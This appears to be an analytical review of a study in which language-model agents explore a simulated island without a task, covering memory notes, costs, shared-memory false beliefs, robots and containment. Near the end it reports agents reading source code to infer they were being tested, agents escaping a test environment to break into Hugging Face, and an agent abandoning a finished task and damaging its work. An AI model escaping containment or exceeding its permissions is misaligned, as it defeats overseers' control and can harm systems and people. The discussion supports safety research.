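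The researchers see the main difference as not having prompted Eko to generate tasks, create, experiment or play. This is true, but the gap is narrower than it sounds. In SOUL.md, the agent is told that it loves exploring and learning new things, which is close to telling it to be curious, as Nachkov and colleagues did. The semantic memory template includes a request for techniques that will be useful later, which is close to asking the agent to prepare. The real differences are that the loop has no step where the agent must announce a task, and that no purpose is announced for the whole exercise.

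The five agents that ran without SOUL.md have a better claim to being something new, because Szeider's agents also had no task but had no world to act in. Without later test scores for those five, however, the study has no evidence that they learned anything.

Before the MIT study, Ye and colleagues showed in May 2026 that a language model can explore without a task and leave notes that improve later results. They kept the model doing the tasks fixed and compared several explorers. Their explorers had 100 steps and were explicitly asked for useful information, whereas an Eko had thirty hours and could waste them. The Eko still wrote down things that helped, which is a new result and a somewhat surprising one, given how little free exploration helped Choi's agents on AppWorld.

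The memory edits also go further than most of this earlier work. Wang and colleagues removed Voyager's whole library, which shows that the library helps but not which parts of it do. Cloos and colleagues removed a single technique, and the score fell on the task that needed it. The edits and recordings together let a reader trace one piece of knowledge from an idle throw, to a line in a text file, to extra towers in a later test, more closely than most studies of learning without a task allow, whether in rats or machines.

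The idea of play as a third approach to training needs stronger support. Choi and colleagues tested an agent that explored freely and one that set itself exercises, and the second had the higher average on all three sets of tests. Their free explorer ran on a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and explored apps rather than an island, so the result may not carry over. But it is the closest thing available to a direct comparison of play and self-set exercises.

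## What using free exploration elsewhere would require

The agents did all four later tasks on a fresh copy of the island they had explored for thirty hours. The platforms were in the same places, and the rock broke in the same way. Cloos and colleagues therefore showed that an agent can prepare for tasks it doesn't yet know about by exploring the place where it will do them. They did not test the agents on a different island, in a software system or in a robot.

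For some uses, the agent's notes only have to work in the place it explored. A company that wants an agent to run its booking software, for example, could let the agent explore a copy of that software first. Transfer matters when the agent can't explore the place where it will work, perhaps because someone else owns it or because mistakes there would do too much damage.

### Which notes could move to another world

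Agent 9's route up the Spire is mostly coordinates, so it would be useless if the Spire were moved. The same file includes advice to throw at a speed of only 0.1 to 0.5 when aiming at a target in mid-jump, which depends on the island's gravity and on the rule in its code for thrown objects. A warning that the body walks in a straight line and stops at obstacles without any message would hold in any world that uses the same MoveTo command.

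The agents' methods are more general. Agent 9 compared a mid-jump throw with a throw from the ground at the same settings, and agent 10 learned that a program's success messages don't prove that a cube has flown. Both lessons would be useful in unfamiliar software. But Opus 4.7 knew a lot about experiments before it reached the island, and so does any newcomer running on the same model. A newcomer most lacks the local notes, which are also the least likely to transfer.

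The memory template makes this worse, because the researchers ask the agent to record only "what is true now" in its semantic file and to leave out how it learned it. An agent arriving on a second island would read conclusions from thirty hours on the first one, but very little about how it had reached them. The researchers could easily add a section for methods.

A second island would also be easy to build, because Clawblox keeps each world in its own script. If the researchers moved the platforms but kept the rules, the agents' notes on physics would still be right, but their coordinates would be wrong. Voyager's library helped in a new *Minecraft* world under much the same conditions, so the notes might help here too. Changing the rules would be a harsher test. If thrown objects no longer kept any of the thrower's velocity, Agent 1 might waste much of its hour on the mid-jump throw recommended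 in its file, which a newcomer would never have tried.

### What thirty hours cost

Cloos and colleagues estimate that model use for all the runs in the paper cost about $8,000. They don't break this down, but the number of runs gives a rough price per hour.

| Runs | Agent-hours |
|---|---|
| Free exploration with Opus 4.7 (18 agents, 30 hours each) | 540 |
| Free exploration with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 (10 agents, 30 hours each) | 300 |
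| Free exploration with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (26 agents, 10 hours each) | 260 |
| Later tasks (26 agents, four tasks of one hour) | 104 |
| Memory edits (120 runs of one hour) | 120 |
| Total | 1,324 |

The average cost is about $6 an hour, or $180 for thirty hours. Opus 4.7 probably cost more than that, but even if its 764 hours accounted for the whole bill, a thirty-hour run would have cost at most about $315.

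A recent *Minecraft* project cost about as much per hour. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, and the team succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Hawking's *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (2026) puts the cost at about $520, which is just under $5 per agent-hour.

These sums are small for a company, especially since it can copy one agent's notes to a thousand others. The elapsed time is harder to reduce. Thirteen agents can explore at once, but each agent has to run its sessions one after another, because every session starts from the notes of the previous one.

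The most demanding requirement is a world that, like the island, can be reset with almost no effort. Faldor's agents died 605 times, or about once every eleven minutes of play for each agent, and still won. Mistakes in business software are seldom so easy to undo. A company can restore the database of a test copy, but it can't unsend an email to a customer. It would have to build a stand-in for every outside system that the software can reach, and the agent would then learn about the stand-ins rather than the real systems.

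### Pooling the agents' discoveries

Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could share what they learn, because different agents recorded different false beliefs. The *Minecraft* team used in-game chat and a shared memory, so sharing can at least work on a long project. But that team had a common goal, and its agents were likely to notice a false belief that kept them from reaching it. On the island, an agent could believe for thirty hours that it couldn't jump and still find plenty to do.

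*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to false claims in a shared memory. Over six rounds, six agents each read their own sources and the shared memory, then proposed claims to add. A fixed rule decided which claims to admit. Another agent answered questions using only the shared memory. When the memory contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this agent repeated the claim 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

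The rules for admitting claims worked poorly. These are the percentages for teams running on Claude Opus 5.

| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one cited source supports it and none contradicts it | 67.2 | 52.9 |
| A language model approves it | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| Two independent sources support it | 25.0 | 10.8 |
| A source labelled as authoritative supports it | 12.0 | 34.8 |

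Only the last rule admitted a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones, and it fails if a false claim carries the right label. The rule about independent sources, which sounds the most sensible, kept out nearly all the true claims because most of them don't arrive with two separate sources.

The island has no authoritative sources, and the agents decide for themselves what to label "verified". But the island does let a second agent repeat an experiment, an option Li and colleagues did not give their agents. Almost any attempt to jump onto a low platform would have exposed agent 12's mistake about jumping. The second agent would have to design its own test, though, because agent 10's faulty juggling program would probably report ten perfect rounds to anyone who ran it.

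It also matters when the agents share. The thirteen agents wrote their files separately, so the twelve files that record how to jump onto a platform are evidence against the one that does not. In their first hour, agent 12 decided that jumping was useless and agent 9 kept getting stuck against the platform walls. If the two had been sharing notes from the start, agent 9 might have accepted agent 12's conclusion and stayed on the ground. Two files would then have contained the same error, and a third agent could have taken that as confirmation.

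In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), all thirteen models made more errors when influenced by other agents. Some recovered well. GPT-5 adopted the group's false version 31 per cent of the time in the short term, but less than 2 per cent of the time later. Others, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, kept the false memory. According to *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, honest agents may also go on remembering and republishing a false claim after the agents that invented it have withdrawn.

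It is probably safer to let the agents explore alone and compare their files at the end. That would also preserve some variety between them, since agents that read the same notes every hour are likely to take up the same projects.

### Robots

The researchers hope that agents could use goal-free exploration to learn to control robots, according to the TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) have already tested Opus 4.7, the model on the island, with a four-legged robot at Anthropic. Its tasks included connecting to the camera and writing a program to detect a beach ball. They compared it with people from an earlier round, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), in which eight employees without robotics expertise worked in two teams, one of them with Claude's help.

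Both human teams had finished four of the tasks. The team without Claude took 361 minutes to finish them, and the team with Claude took 181. Opus 4.7 finished them on its own in 9 minutes and 35 seconds. Less than a year before, Opus 4.1 had failed to get past connecting to the robot.

Opus 4.7 could not get the robot to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball back towards the start, but didn't control it well enough to get it there. People using a hand-held controller managed it after some practice, by watching where the ball went and adjusting the next push. Ilie and colleagues did not test low-level control, such as working out how the motors should move the legs.

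An agent on the island avoids most of these difficulties. The server reports the exact position of every object, and a successful Pickup command never drops anything. Agents handled fast actions by setting the delays in advance, which works when a simulated cube does nearly the same thing every time, but a beach ball on a real floor is less predictable.

Thirty hours alone with the ball might well help, since Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could program a robot to fetch it with more time and better supporting software. But those hours would be harder to arrange with a physical robot. On the island, agent 9 deliberately walked off the edge to get inside the ring, and a robot that did this would need repairs. Somebody would also have to charge the robot and put the ball back, and thirteen parallel runs would require thirteen robots.

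A robot exploring freely could also endanger people nearby. In the first round of Project Fetch, a runaway robot almost rammed one of the human teams. In the second, a researcher approved the model's commands, but doing that for thirty hours would take most of a working week. Even a harmless robot can get stuck. eWeek's *Glimpse Into the Chaotic Mind of an AI-Powered Vacuum* describes an Andon Labs test in which a language model controlled a robot that had trouble docking with its charger. The model diagnosed itself with "dock-dependency issues" and began writing a musical.

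The obvious way to avoid these drawbacks is to let the agent explore a simulation and then give its notes to the robot. MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data* describes SceneSmith, a system from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute that uses AI agents to create simulated settings. In it, MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake says that physics engines have improved a great deal, but that making simulated places rich and varied enough is still hard. The island, with fourteen loose objects, is much simpler than a kitchen.

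An agent that explores a simulation also learns the simulation's quirks. Agent 9 noted that jumping down from the Summit causes "no fall damage", which is true on the island but could destroy a robot that relied on it. Checking the notes against the simulation would not catch this problem. It would catch Agent 9's note that a block keeps all of the thrower's velocity, but that error is harmless because the note would be right for a robot.

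### Why the researchers sealed the island

In the early runs without a sandbox, agents read the island's source code, found parallel runs and worked out that they were in an experiment. This was not necessarily hostile, since a folder on the computer is as much a part of the surroundings as a cube to an agent asked to explore. But it would have spoiled the study, because an agent that has read the code doesn't have to discover that the rock makes cubes, and agents in contact with one another no longer have separate histories. An agent that suspects it is in an experiment may also behave as it thinks the experimenters want.

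The researchers put each agent in a sandbox, a software barrier that gives the agent its own view of the file system and blocks every network connection except the one to the island. They also used the system prompt to instruct each agent to work only inside its own folder. The sandbox is supposed to hold even if an agent ignores that instruction.

An agent without a task is, in one respect, harder to seal off than an agent with one. If the job is to sort invoices, a developer can list the files the agent needs and block the rest. Free exploration has no such list, so the developer has to consider everything the agent could reach and what it might do there. That was manageable for an island with six commands, but it would be much harder for an agent exploring a company's network. In 2026, OpenAI agents did leave a test environment and break into the AI platform Hugging Face, as the evaluator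 METR reported in August. Hawking mentions a separate case involving Australia's public healthcare system.

### When an agent should not play

Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that chooses its own activities may be less inclined to follow instructions, which could weaken the oversight that keeps agents under control. They want an agent to explore freely where that is appropriate and do as it is told elsewhere, as people expect of a child. Training a model only to play could upset this balance, so they want researchers to develop play together with existing safety methods and to add monitoring and containment while the agent plays.

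They also stress the choice of setting, writing that a road or a factory is "no place to improvise". Wright gives the example of a self-driving car left in London to work out the rules of the road, which would probably cause mass casualties.

One of the one-hour tests shows the problem on a small scale. The newcomer that discovered rock-shattering declared its task complete, went off to explore, and knocked over one of its finished towers by throwing rocks. It rebuilt the tower and added more, so exploring was worthwhile on the island. In a warehouse, an agent exploring this way might damage a customer's order.

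The researchers propose to develop play by designing better worlds and by strengthening the models' own inclination to play. The second proposal seems riskier. A developer can delete SOUL.md before an agent starts work, but an inclination in the weights is present whenever the model is used. Opus 4.7 may already have a good deal of this inclination, since removing SOUL.md did not clearly narrow what the agents did.

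It would help to know whether an agent reliably stops exploring when given a task, which the researchers have not reported. They could get a first answer from their recordings of the later tasks by counting how often agents left an assigned goal unfinished to do something else, and comparing the agents that had explored for 30 hours with the newcomers.

The island makes monitoring unusually easy, because Clawblox records every run and the agents keep their notes in plain English. But someone has to review the recordings, and the main experiment alone produced 390 hours of them. The memory files are shorter and matter more, because the agent would take them into its next task. Liang and Fernández Fisac found that notes from harmless chores led agents to skip checks in high-stakes tasks, and an agent that has spent thirty hours where nothing could break may have written many such notes. Before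 the agent controls a robot, a developer should read its notes and delete any about jumping off ledges.
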